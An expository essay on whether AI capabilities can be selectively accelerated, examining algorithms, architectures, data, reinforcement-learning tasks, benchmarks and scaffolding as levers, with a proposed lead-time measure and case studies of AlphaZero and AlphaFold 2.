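# Can AI Capabilities Be Accelerated Selectively? Algorithms, Architectures, Data, Tasks and Metrics as Levers

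## The claim to be tested, and how to measure selective acceleration

AI systems tend to improve at many tasks at once. A new language model usually writes better code than last year's, solves harder mathematics problems and makes fewer mistakes when summarising documents. Selective acceleration is the attempt to bring one capability or application forward in time by more than the others. A capability here is what a system can do on a class of tasks, as measured by a stated test. An application is a use of capabilities, such as drug design or forecasting. Much of the interest in selective acceleration comes from people who want protective applications to exist before dangerous ones do.

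*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, claims that people can aim almost all the inputs to an AI application at one chosen use. They can collect data for that use, write a metric that grades performance on it, build software for it around an existing model, or persuade a company to spend computing power on it. A footnote makes an exception for learning algorithms and, "in most cases", architectures, which it describes as "typically too general to differentially accelerate specific applications". The footnote is one sentence long and gives no example. If the footnote is right, a better training method becomes available to every application at once, including dangerous ones.

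When developers train a system to score well on one metric, it may also get better at other tasks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call this effect spillover in another footnote. They say the ideal metric for selective acceleration has little spillover, but that some spillover does not rule out a differential benefit on the target. The exception for algorithms is therefore partly a matter of degree. Every input may have some spillover, so we want to know how much each one has.

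### How developers build a model, and where each lever acts

A lever here is any input a developer can change: the learning algorithm, the architecture, the data, the tasks and rewards, the metrics, the scaffolding or the compute. Levers act at different stages of a model's construction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models (2026) provides a worked example by publishing the data, code and intermediate versions of six language models. Most developers keep such materials private.

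Developers start from an architecture, the structure of the network. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Most leading general models use the transformer, an architecture whose "attention" mechanism picks out which parts of the input matter for interpreting the rest. The largest K2-Horizon model is a transformer with about 375 billion weights, of which it uses about 23 billion for any given piece of text. One of the mid-sized models has a sparser design and a new form of attention. It was trained on the same data as a conventional model in the same family and uses one-seventh as many weights at a time, yet it scores within a few points of that model on every benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) the team ran. This is roughly consistent with the Forethought footnote, since the change reduced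 the computation needed to run the whole model and favoured no particular task.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights using data or reward. It is first used in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage, which took most of the compute. "Compute" means both the chips and the number of calculations they perform, and it is a lever at every stage.

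Data is a lever in pre-training too. The K2 Team chose its mix of web pages, code and mathematics by predicting which mix would lead to the best benchmark scores, so metrics were already shaping the model at this stage. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. It places web documents and benchmark questions in a shared numerical space, where similar texts lie close together, and scores a sample of the documents by their closeness to the questions. A small classifier then extends the scores to the whole collection, and developers can train on the best-ranked part. Even the top-ranked documents only moderately resemble any benchmark question.

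Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then refine. The K2 Team added an intermediate stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents and more records of software agents at work. In fine-tuning itself, developers train an existing model further on a narrower set of data. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Data is almost the only lever here, because the learning algorithm can stay the same from one subject to the next.

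In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The levers are the tasks and the rule that assigns the reward. From the same starting point, the K2 Team trained five separate "experts" in search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following. All five used nearly the same learning algorithm. A model tries the same task between 8 and 128 times, and a checker scores each attempt. The algorithm makes attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The team adjusted settings such as the learning rate for each expert, but the search expert became one by practising with a search engine on questions with known answers. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished with another round of fine-tuning.

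Scaffolding, which comes last, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a fixed procedure. It is why the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, the system built on it. Scaffolding can change a model's score without changing its weights. In one K2-Horizon evaluation, accuracy on a test of tool use rose from 74.65% to 76.98% after the team fixed software that had been leaving some fields out of the tool descriptions it gave the model. Compute matters again here, because developers can let a model produce long chains of intermediate reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent gains have come increasingly from this extra reasoning and from the refining stages, and less from larger models alone.

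### Better, better than elsewhere, and earlier

Claims of selective acceleration often conflate three achievements: making a model better at X, making it better at X than at other things, and making X arrive earlier than it would have. The K2-Horizon results show how much these can differ. The table gives scores for the base model and for the merged model, before the final fine-tuning.

| Test | Capability | Base model | Merged model | Gain in points |
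|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Search | 59.2 | 68.1 | 8.9 |
| τ³-Banking | Tool use | 11.0 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| GDPval | Knowledge work | 45.2 | 59.3 | 14.2 |
| HLE | Scientific reasoning | 15.9 | 20.0 | 4.1 |
| IFBench | Instruction following | 53.0 | 65.2 | 12.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks (no expert) | 37.8 | 46.1 | 8.3 |

The model clearly got better at search, but it gained nearly as many points on Terminal-Bench, for which the team had trained no expert. Its gain there was twice its gain on the scientific test, for which the team had trained one. The knowledge-work expert's training helps explain the spillover, since it involved running code and issuing shell commands, skills that Terminal-Bench also tests. Anyone who saw only the search score would have thought the search training was more selective than it was.

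One should expect some such spread. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). The median was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, only slightly below the 0.79 within a category. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single statistical component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. The remaining variation may be real specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it do well as agents and worse at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one number per model predicts most scores well, with exceptions where models specialise.

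These correlations are weaker evidence against selective acceleration than they may seem, because they come from models built by companies that were mostly trying to improve everything at once with more compute and data. They don't show what would happen if someone tried hard to improve one capability. But since they show that capabilities tend to improve together, a gain on the target capability is little evidence of selective acceleration until it is compared with gains elsewhere.

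The third achievement, making X arrive earlier, depends on what would have happened otherwise. A specialised system that beats every general model today may have brought its capability forward by only a few weeks if the next general model was about to match it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls the ways this can happen "futility dynamics". Companies may already be filling the most profitable openings, or may cut back their own work when someone else does it. Better models may make the effort unnecessary, and later automation may make it trivial to repeat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt estimate that some applications, most likely the fashionable and obviously lucrative ones, could be accelerated by a few weeks or months, and those with weaker incentives by many months or even years. Forethought's appendix adds that a short lead can still be worth having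 if it falls at a crucial time or if the benefits of starting early compound.

### Lead time and selectivity

To compare cases as different as protein structures and programming contests, we need a common unit, and months work better than points. Lead time is the number of months between a targeted effort reaching some level of performance and general models reaching it without that effort. A general model is one that developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks. We can count the months directly if both dates are on record, but otherwise we have to rely on the following estimate. We devised it for the cases that follow, and none of the works named here defines it.

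Suppose general progress adds *r* points a month to scores on some test, and a targeted effort adds *s* points on top. General models will then need *s*/*r* months to catch up:

lead = *s* / *r*

Selectivity is the lead on the target minus the average lead on everything else:

selectivity = lead on the target − average lead elsewhere

The spillover is the average lead on the other tests, converted into months. The conversion uses a separate *r* for each test, because twelve points may be a year's progress on one test and a month's on another.

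As an example with invented numbers, suppose general models gain 2 points a month on a forecasting test and on each of several unrelated tests. One team trains a model on forecasting questions, which raises its forecasting score by 12 points and its scores on the other tests by an average of 1 point. The model's lead is 12/2 = 6 months on forecasting and 1/2 = 0.5 months elsewhere, so its selectivity is 5.5 months. Another team finds a better learning algorithm that adds 12 points on every test. Its lead is 6 months on forecasting and also 6 months on the other tests, so its selectivity is zero.

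If the Forethought claim is right, work on data, metrics, scaffolding or compute allocation should be able to produce clearly positive selectivity, while learning algorithms and most architectures should produce selectivity close to zero, however large the lead.

Selectivity can also exceed the lead if the effort makes a model worse at other things. The K2 Team trains its experts separately partly for this reason, because when a model trains on several domains together, unbalanced rewards can improve some quickly at the expense of others. A lead shrinks when general progress speeds up. If general progress is 4 points a month, the 12 points in the example amount to a lead of three months instead of six. Those three months may not be less valuable, because Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that when progress is rapid, a small difference in time can mean a large difference in what is technically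 possible.

### Where the measure fails

The formula treats every point on a test as an equal step, which is false near the top and bottom of the scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the relation between a model's general capability and its score on a given benchmark. On such a curve, a model that improves at a steady pace gains points fastest around 50%, and at 95% it gains them at about a fifth of that rate. If general models gain 2 points a month at 50%, as in the invented example, they would take a little over five months to go from 94% to 96%, where the formula would give one. The formula can just as easily overstate a lead, because a gap of 2 points near the ceiling may be noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level observed and the differences between them are no longer statistically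 reliable. A lead measured on such a test deserves little trust. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. Converting points into months helps with comparisons between tests, but it doesn't correct for unequal steps within a test.

Uneven progress causes a different error. General models improve in jumps, when a company releases a new one. If a release adds 12 points every six months, the average is 2 points a month, and the formula converts any 12-point gain into a six-month lead. That is correct for a team that makes the gain the day after a release, but a team that makes it a week before the next release will lead for only a week. Progress is also uneven between subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current capabilities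 "jagged", and notes that models trained to reason step by step improved most in mathematics, coding and science. A rate measured in one of those subjects would make a lead in a slower-moving subject look shorter than it was.

The most awkward failure occurs when the general model in the comparison has also benefited from the lever being tested. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. At equal pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, none of them from the tests themselves. Both gaps, which could be mistaken for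 general progress, shrank to half a point, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra practice than the newer ones, most likely because the newer models' developers had already included similar material in pre-training.

The same study also compared the models on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no significant lead in the standard format, but they had a large lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice. The developers' efforts had therefore improved performance on new subject matter, but only when the format matched MMLU's.

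This can make the measure understate or overstate selectivity. Part of *r* already comes from targeted work, so a specialist who fine-tunes a model on mathematics problems and compares it with the latest general model will find a small lead and may conclude that fine-tuning does little, even though both models have been fine-tuned. Some apparent selectivity is also only familiarity with a type of question, which a rival model can acquire with little training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a short round of reinforcement learning, starting from a single example and with no separate training set, brings model rankings on GSM8K and a related mathematics test into much closer agreement.

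Giving every model the same practice before a test shows whether a lead came from the practice. It cannot show how many months the lead lasted outside the test, where rival models did not all get that practice at the same time. Measuring that requires knowing what data went into the general model and when, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers disclose little about their training data.

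## Why learning algorithms tend to improve many tasks at once

Forethought's footnote does not explain why a learning algorithm should be too general to bring forward just one application. The usual explanation is based on inductive bias, an assumption built into an algorithm or architecture that makes some patterns easier to learn than others. If most useful tasks contain the same kinds of pattern, an algorithm that gets better at finding them will improve at most useful tasks. This explanation depends on real tasks being alike in this way, and a well-known theorem from the 1990s shows that mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that they are.

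### The no-free-lunch theorem

A supervised learning algorithm learns from correctly labelled examples and must then label new ones. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all such algorithms have the same accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples. With two labels, that average is 50%, the same as random guessing, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023).

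Three points, A, B and C, can each have the label 0 or 1, which makes eight possible labellings, few enough to check by hand. The algorithm receives the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. The table compares a rule that copies B's label with a rule that reverses it.

| A | B | C | Copy B | Reverse B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
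| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both rules are right for four of the eight possible labellings, and no rule can do better. Whatever the labels of A and B, C can still be 0 or 1, and any prediction is right in exactly one of those two cases.

This seems to imply that an algorithm can improve on some tasks only by getting worse on the rest. Every improvement would then be selective, and Forethought's footnote would be wrong.

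Wolpert and William Macready proved a companion theorem in 1997 for search, where an algorithm looks for the lowest value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates the theorem with a method that moves downhill and one that moves uphill. Over all possible functions, the downhill method loses to the uphill method as often as it wins, even though the goal is to find low values.

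Wolpert also shows what breaks the tie. In simplified form, an algorithm's expected performance is a sum over all possible problems *f*:

expected performance = Σ *P*(*f*) × (performance on *f*)

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that problem *f* occurs. The theorem assumes every problem is equally likely. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the labellings 000 and 111 each occur 35% of the time and the other six 5% each. The copying rule is then right 80% of the time and the reversing rule 20%.

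### Do real tasks share enough structure?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real tasks are like this second case. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Almost all possible data have no structure in this sense. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets can be compressed far more than that. An algorithm biased towards simple patterns can therefore do well on most real tasks, and it does worse only on patternless tasks that nobody needs to solve.

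The argument also depends on neural networks having such a bias. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other. The researchers also found that the probability GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to number sequences fell exponentially as the sequences became more complex. Untrained language models with random weights also assigned higher probabilities to simpler sequences.

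Wolpert argues that appeals to simplicity do not refute the theorem. Anyone who shows that some real problems are more likely than others must also show, he says, that the likely ones suit the algorithm in question. In his view, work that claims to refute the theorem using algorithmic complexity merely assumes a convenient *P*(*f*). He adds that scientists already rely on such an assumption when they choose the method that did best on held-out data, since choosing the method that did worst would work equally well over all possible problems.

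This disagreement has limited bearing on selective acceleration, because Goldblum and colleagues need only evidence about the tasks people have, not a proof that holds for every conceivable world, and their experiments provide such evidence. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives a further reason to doubt the theorem's practical force. The search theorem applies to a set of equally likely functions only if shuffling any function's outputs among its inputs always produces another function in the set. Heights on a map fail this condition because shuffling them produces noise instead of a landscape. Igel and Toussaint report that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet it.

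The reply doesn't establish how much structure real tasks share. A bias towards simplicity may help with nearly all of them, while some also have structure of their own that a narrower bias could exploit. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure, where the same step applies repeatedly to its own result.

### Built-in assumptions and the amount of data

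A narrower bias helps most when data are scarce. The standard example is image recognition. Convolutional networks, the dominant design of the 2010s, apply the same small filters to every part of an image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn most of these regularities from examples.

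*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, published in 2020 by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, is the best-known comparison of transformers and convolutional networks on images. When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on about 300 million, they scored higher. The largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard test, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same images, and it took about a quarter of the compute to train.

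Goldblum and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared a vision transformer with GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network. GoogLeNet did better on two small sets of images and worse on the larger ImageNet. They then averaged the two networks' outputs, with a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless the transformer fitted the training data better. The combination did well on both small and large sets. They conclude that designers should encourage useful patterns without ruling out others, so that one model can serve at every scale.

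A design with a built-in assumption about images can outperform a more general design on images until someone collects enough data for the general design to learn the same regularities. Where nobody can collect that much data, the lead may last much longer.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton generalized this pattern to AI research as a whole. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and that general methods that use growing computing power keep overtaking these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same succession in computer vision, where convolutional networks replaced hand-designed image features and transformers can now do the work of both.

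Sutton's essay grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but argues that progress with it later levels off. The essay is often read as an argument against specialised designs, yet someone who wants a protective application a year or two earlier could accept everything in it and still build a specialised system, because they need only a temporary lead.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that machine learning still relied on human knowledge. Convolutional networks succeeded partly because people had built an assumption about images into them, and people still had to design the architecture and prepare the data for each kind of problem. If much of the human contribution now lies in the data and the choice of task, a developer can aim a general algorithm at a single use without changing it.

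### One algorithm, three board games

AlphaZero is the clearest example of this. The AI company DeepMind described it in December 2017 and published the full results a year later. The system learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search procedure used those estimates to look ahead. The results of the games then became training data for the network.

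DeepMind used the same algorithm and basic network for all three games. It mainly changed the rules and how the program represented the board and the moves. It trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and using thousands of Google's specialised chips.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games |
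| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

The algorithm was general, but each trained network could play only the game it had practised. DeepMind achieved this complete selectivity by choosing the task and paying for the compute, with an algorithm that favoured none of the three games. Anyone with another game to solve could then use the same algorithm, as one would expect from Forethought's footnote.

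The lead over general models was also very long. In August 2025, more than seven and a half years after AlphaZero beat Stockfish, Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held a chess tournament for general language models. One of them, Kimi K2, forfeited all four games of its match because it could not produce legal moves. The length of this gap may be misleading, though, because language-model developers had little reason to work on chess, and a model can call a chess program to find strong moves. AlphaZero also did not make superhuman chess arrive earlier, because Stockfish was already stronger than any human player.

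### How far benchmark scores rise together

Developers of modern language models train one model for everything, rather than separate networks like AlphaZero's three. To measure how closely scores on different benchmarks rise together, researchers often use principal component analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and usually rescale the columns to have the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

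The share of variance that the first component explains is largely a restatement of how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If *n* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the share is:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used 12 benchmarks of general capability and found an average correlation between them of 0.675 across chat models. The formula gives a share of 70.2%, close to the 70.8% they report. If the 12 benchmarks were unrelated, the share would be about 8%.

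*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to openly available base models from 21 families. The table has no model count for Epoch AI because Epoch AI selected models by how many scores they had.

| Analysis | Models | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | nearly 80% |
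| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | about 50% |

In the study by Ruan and colleagues, the first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Within each model family, it rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, though some families get more capability than others from the same compute. The second component gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. The first three components explain about 97% of the variance. The sample included models trained specifically on code, such as StarCoder, so deliberate specialisation does show up in such an analysis. However, it accounts for little of the variation when most of the models are generalists of very different sizes.

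Epoch AI uses the common component to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks, including old ones on which recent models all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores and places both on a single scale. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, which is expected because they are among its inputs. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to performance on some benchmarks.

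### Why correlation doesn't settle the matter

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

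As the previous section noted, companies tend to improve everything at once, which can produce a correlation between test scores even among models of the same age. Suppose that practice on code improves only coding and practice on mathematics improves only mathematics. A developer who trains on both every year will produce models that score 10 points on each test, then 20, then 30. The two scores are perfectly correlated, yet if the developer dropped the mathematics practice, only the coding score would keep rising.

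Epoch AI calls this imaginary case the "contingent" world. It contrasts this with a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI's analyst counts the smaller second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, has concentrated on coding agents. The spillover to Terminal-Bench in the K2 Team's results is evidence for the deep world.

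### Changing one lever at a time

An experiment can separate the levers where a table of scores cannot. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained language models while changing one thing at a time, and added published models for comparison. They measured loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the correct text. Across more than 6,000 saved versions of the models, the loss on one dataset predicted the loss on another through a curve of this form:

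*L*₂ ≈ *K*(*L*₁ − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the model's losses on the two datasets, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses it could reach on them, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. As a model improves, it moves down the curve and its loss falls on both datasets. An intervention that favours one dataset over the other would put the model on a different curve.

Changing the pre-training data moved the models to a clearly different curve. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, hardly moved them. Changing how text is split into tokens usually made only a small difference, and changing the model size or the learning algorithm's settings made almost none. The changes other than data can still make training more efficient or better, but in this experiment they didn't help with one dataset more than the curve already implies.

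This is the most direct support for the Forethought footnote. If ordinary progress moves models down the same curve, a better algorithm gives the same lead in months on every test, even where the gains in points differ, so its selectivity is zero. But the support is limited, because the researchers' own models had only about 420 million weights, and the tests covered common sense and general knowledge but not programming. Both architectures were also designed for language in general.

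In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether algorithmic gains carry over from one scale to another, measuring each gain by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same loss. Most of the changes they tested, including new activation functions and learning-rate schedules, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two at any scale. But replacing the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023, the reduction was a factor of 352.

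A later change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data saved another factor of 3.7 on the same extrapolation. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the estimated progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. The exact multiples also depend heavily on the fitted slope for LSTMs.

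Gundlach and colleagues did not test whether the gains were larger for some tasks than for others. But they concluded that developers with large computing budgets benefit much more from such algorithms than developers with small ones. This matters to anyone hoping to speed up protective work, because even an algorithm that is equally useful for every task can help a university laboratory or a charity much less than it helps a large company.

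### Architectures tuned to one kind of data

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could make an architecture selective by changing its activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to the numbers passing through its layers. They replaced the standard curves with adjustable ones and tuned these on a single task. Then they fixed the tuned curves and used them to train new models on the same task and on others.

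The tuned networks could learn small exercises, such as adding four-digit numbers, two to three times faster than standard transformers. This benefit seldom carried over to other exercises, except very similar ones such as adding the same numbers written backwards, and many tuned networks did worse than standard transformers elsewhere. The gains on ordinary text and code were small, but they carried over well from one dataset to another.

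A larger study by the same group, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trained more than 6,000 models on seven datasets. The tuned curves consisted of only 128 numbers, and they improved results on each of the seven datasets when tuned on that dataset. Curves tuned on natural language also helped with code and matched the standard design on mathematics, but curves tuned on mathematics questions made models worse than the standard design on both language and code.

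The mathematics results became more selective as the target narrowed. The tuned curves raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for models trained on all types of question, and often by 3.5 to 7.5 points for models trained on a single type. The researchers also repeated the tuning on text with scrambled tokens, which preserved each token's frequency but destroyed the order. The resulting curves worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have captured something about the text's structure.

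These results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Llama and Mamba come from years of research in which people kept the designs that worked on broad mixtures of text and dropped the others. Published architectures may be general largely because people selected them for generality. Someone who tunes an architecture for mathematics alone can get one that improves performance on mathematics but worsens it on other tasks, a selectivity greater than the lead, as the previous section defines those terms.

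The footnote's "in most cases" therefore fits architectures well. There is less evidence about learning algorithms, but it points more consistently towards generality. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, changes to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, had almost no selective effect. Teney and colleagues expect that optimisers could also favour particular kinds of data, but they tested only activation functions. Their models had 40 to 120 million weights, and they judged most of these models by how well the models predicted text. They leave open whether the benefits would hold in much larger models.

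## Architectures built for one problem: protein structures and grid puzzles

AlphaFold 2 is a full-scale selective architecture, unlike the small experimental models that Teney and colleagues tuned. DeepMind designed it to predict the shapes of proteins, which is all it does, and in 2020 it beat every rival by a wide margin. That makes it the best candidate for showing that an architecture can bring one application forward. Several tiny networks for grid puzzles, published in 2025, seem at first to be further examples.

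### The protein problem and its contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. Reading the order of the amino acids (the sequence) is easy, but determining one structure can take months or years of laboratory work. When Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, laboratories had determined around 100,000 structures, while biologists knew billions of sequences. Predicting the structure from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

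Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet released, and give the teams only the sequences. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 entries, call the contest "doubly blind" because the teams don't know the answers and the assessors don't know whose prediction they are judging. Since nobody can practise on the test proteins, a lead at CASP is more trustworthy than a lead on most AI benchmarks.

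The main score is GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the true one and check how far each amino acid is from its correct position:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

*P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A prediction with 60% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score about 84. Researchers consider predictions that score above 90 close to the quality of laboratory results.

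In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2's average GDT_TS over 96 targets was 88, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had worked on the same problem, compared the result to having 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012.

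### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, many of them versions of the same protein in other species. It lines up their sequences in a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain. Columns that vary together therefore suggest which parts of the protein touch. AlphaFold 2 can also use the structure of a related protein if laboratories have already solved it.

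Another table, the pair representation, has one cell for every pair of amino acids. Each cell contains a list of numbers encoding the network's current estimate of how those two amino acids are positioned relative to each other. For a protein of 384 amino acids, the table has 147,456 cells.

Both tables then pass through 48 blocks of a network called the Evoformer, a transformer with unusual wiring. In every block, each table updates the other. The pair table also updates itself in triangles. If amino acids *i* and *k* are close together, and so are *k* and *j*, then *i* and *j* cannot be far apart:

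distance(*i*, *j*) ≤ distance(*i*, *k*) + distance(*k*, *j*)

The network doesn't enforce this rule. Instead, when it updates the cell for *i* and *j*, it looks at the cells that link each of them to every third amino acid *k*. In simplified form, one of these triangle updates is:

*z*ᵢⱼ ← *z*ᵢⱼ + Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ × *b*ⱼₖ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the content of the cell, and *a* and *b* are learned transformations of the other cells. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 papers before publication, describes the triangle updates as an example of how to put expert knowledge into a network. The designers used geometry to decide which parts of the network could easily exchange information, and let the network learn how to use that information.

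A component called the structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece with its own position and orientation, starts with all the pieces in the same place, and moves them in steps. It can temporarily break the chain, so it can correct one region without disturbing the rest. The module uses a form of attention that works on points in space and gives equivalent results however the protein is rotated. Finally, AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the start of the network and repeats the whole process up to three times, which DeepMind calls recycling.

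DeepMind first trained the network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It then used this version to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, and trained a new version from scratch on a mixture of three-quarters predicted structures and one-quarter experimental ones.

### Which parts earned the score

DeepMind's lead seems to have come mainly from AlphaFold 2's architecture and training procedure, which are hard to separate because DeepMind developed them together. Data seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because every team could use the Protein Data Bank and several also used the Big Fantastic Database, a collection of 2.2 billion protein sequences that AlphaFold 2 relied on. Compute doesn't explain it either, since training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. AlQuraishi had expected to find that DeepMind had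 used brute force on some problems, with computing power that other groups lacked, but concluded that "the truth appears to be almost exactly the opposite". He credits new ideas and very good software engineering.

Jumper and colleagues tried to separate them with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. They concluded that many different mechanisms contribute to the accuracy. Networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle update, attention or multiplication, still predicted accurate structures, though having both was better. Training on predicted structures improved accuracy considerably, but the network reached high accuracy without it. Leaving out either of two large collections of environmental sequences lowered GDT by less than 1 point, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points.

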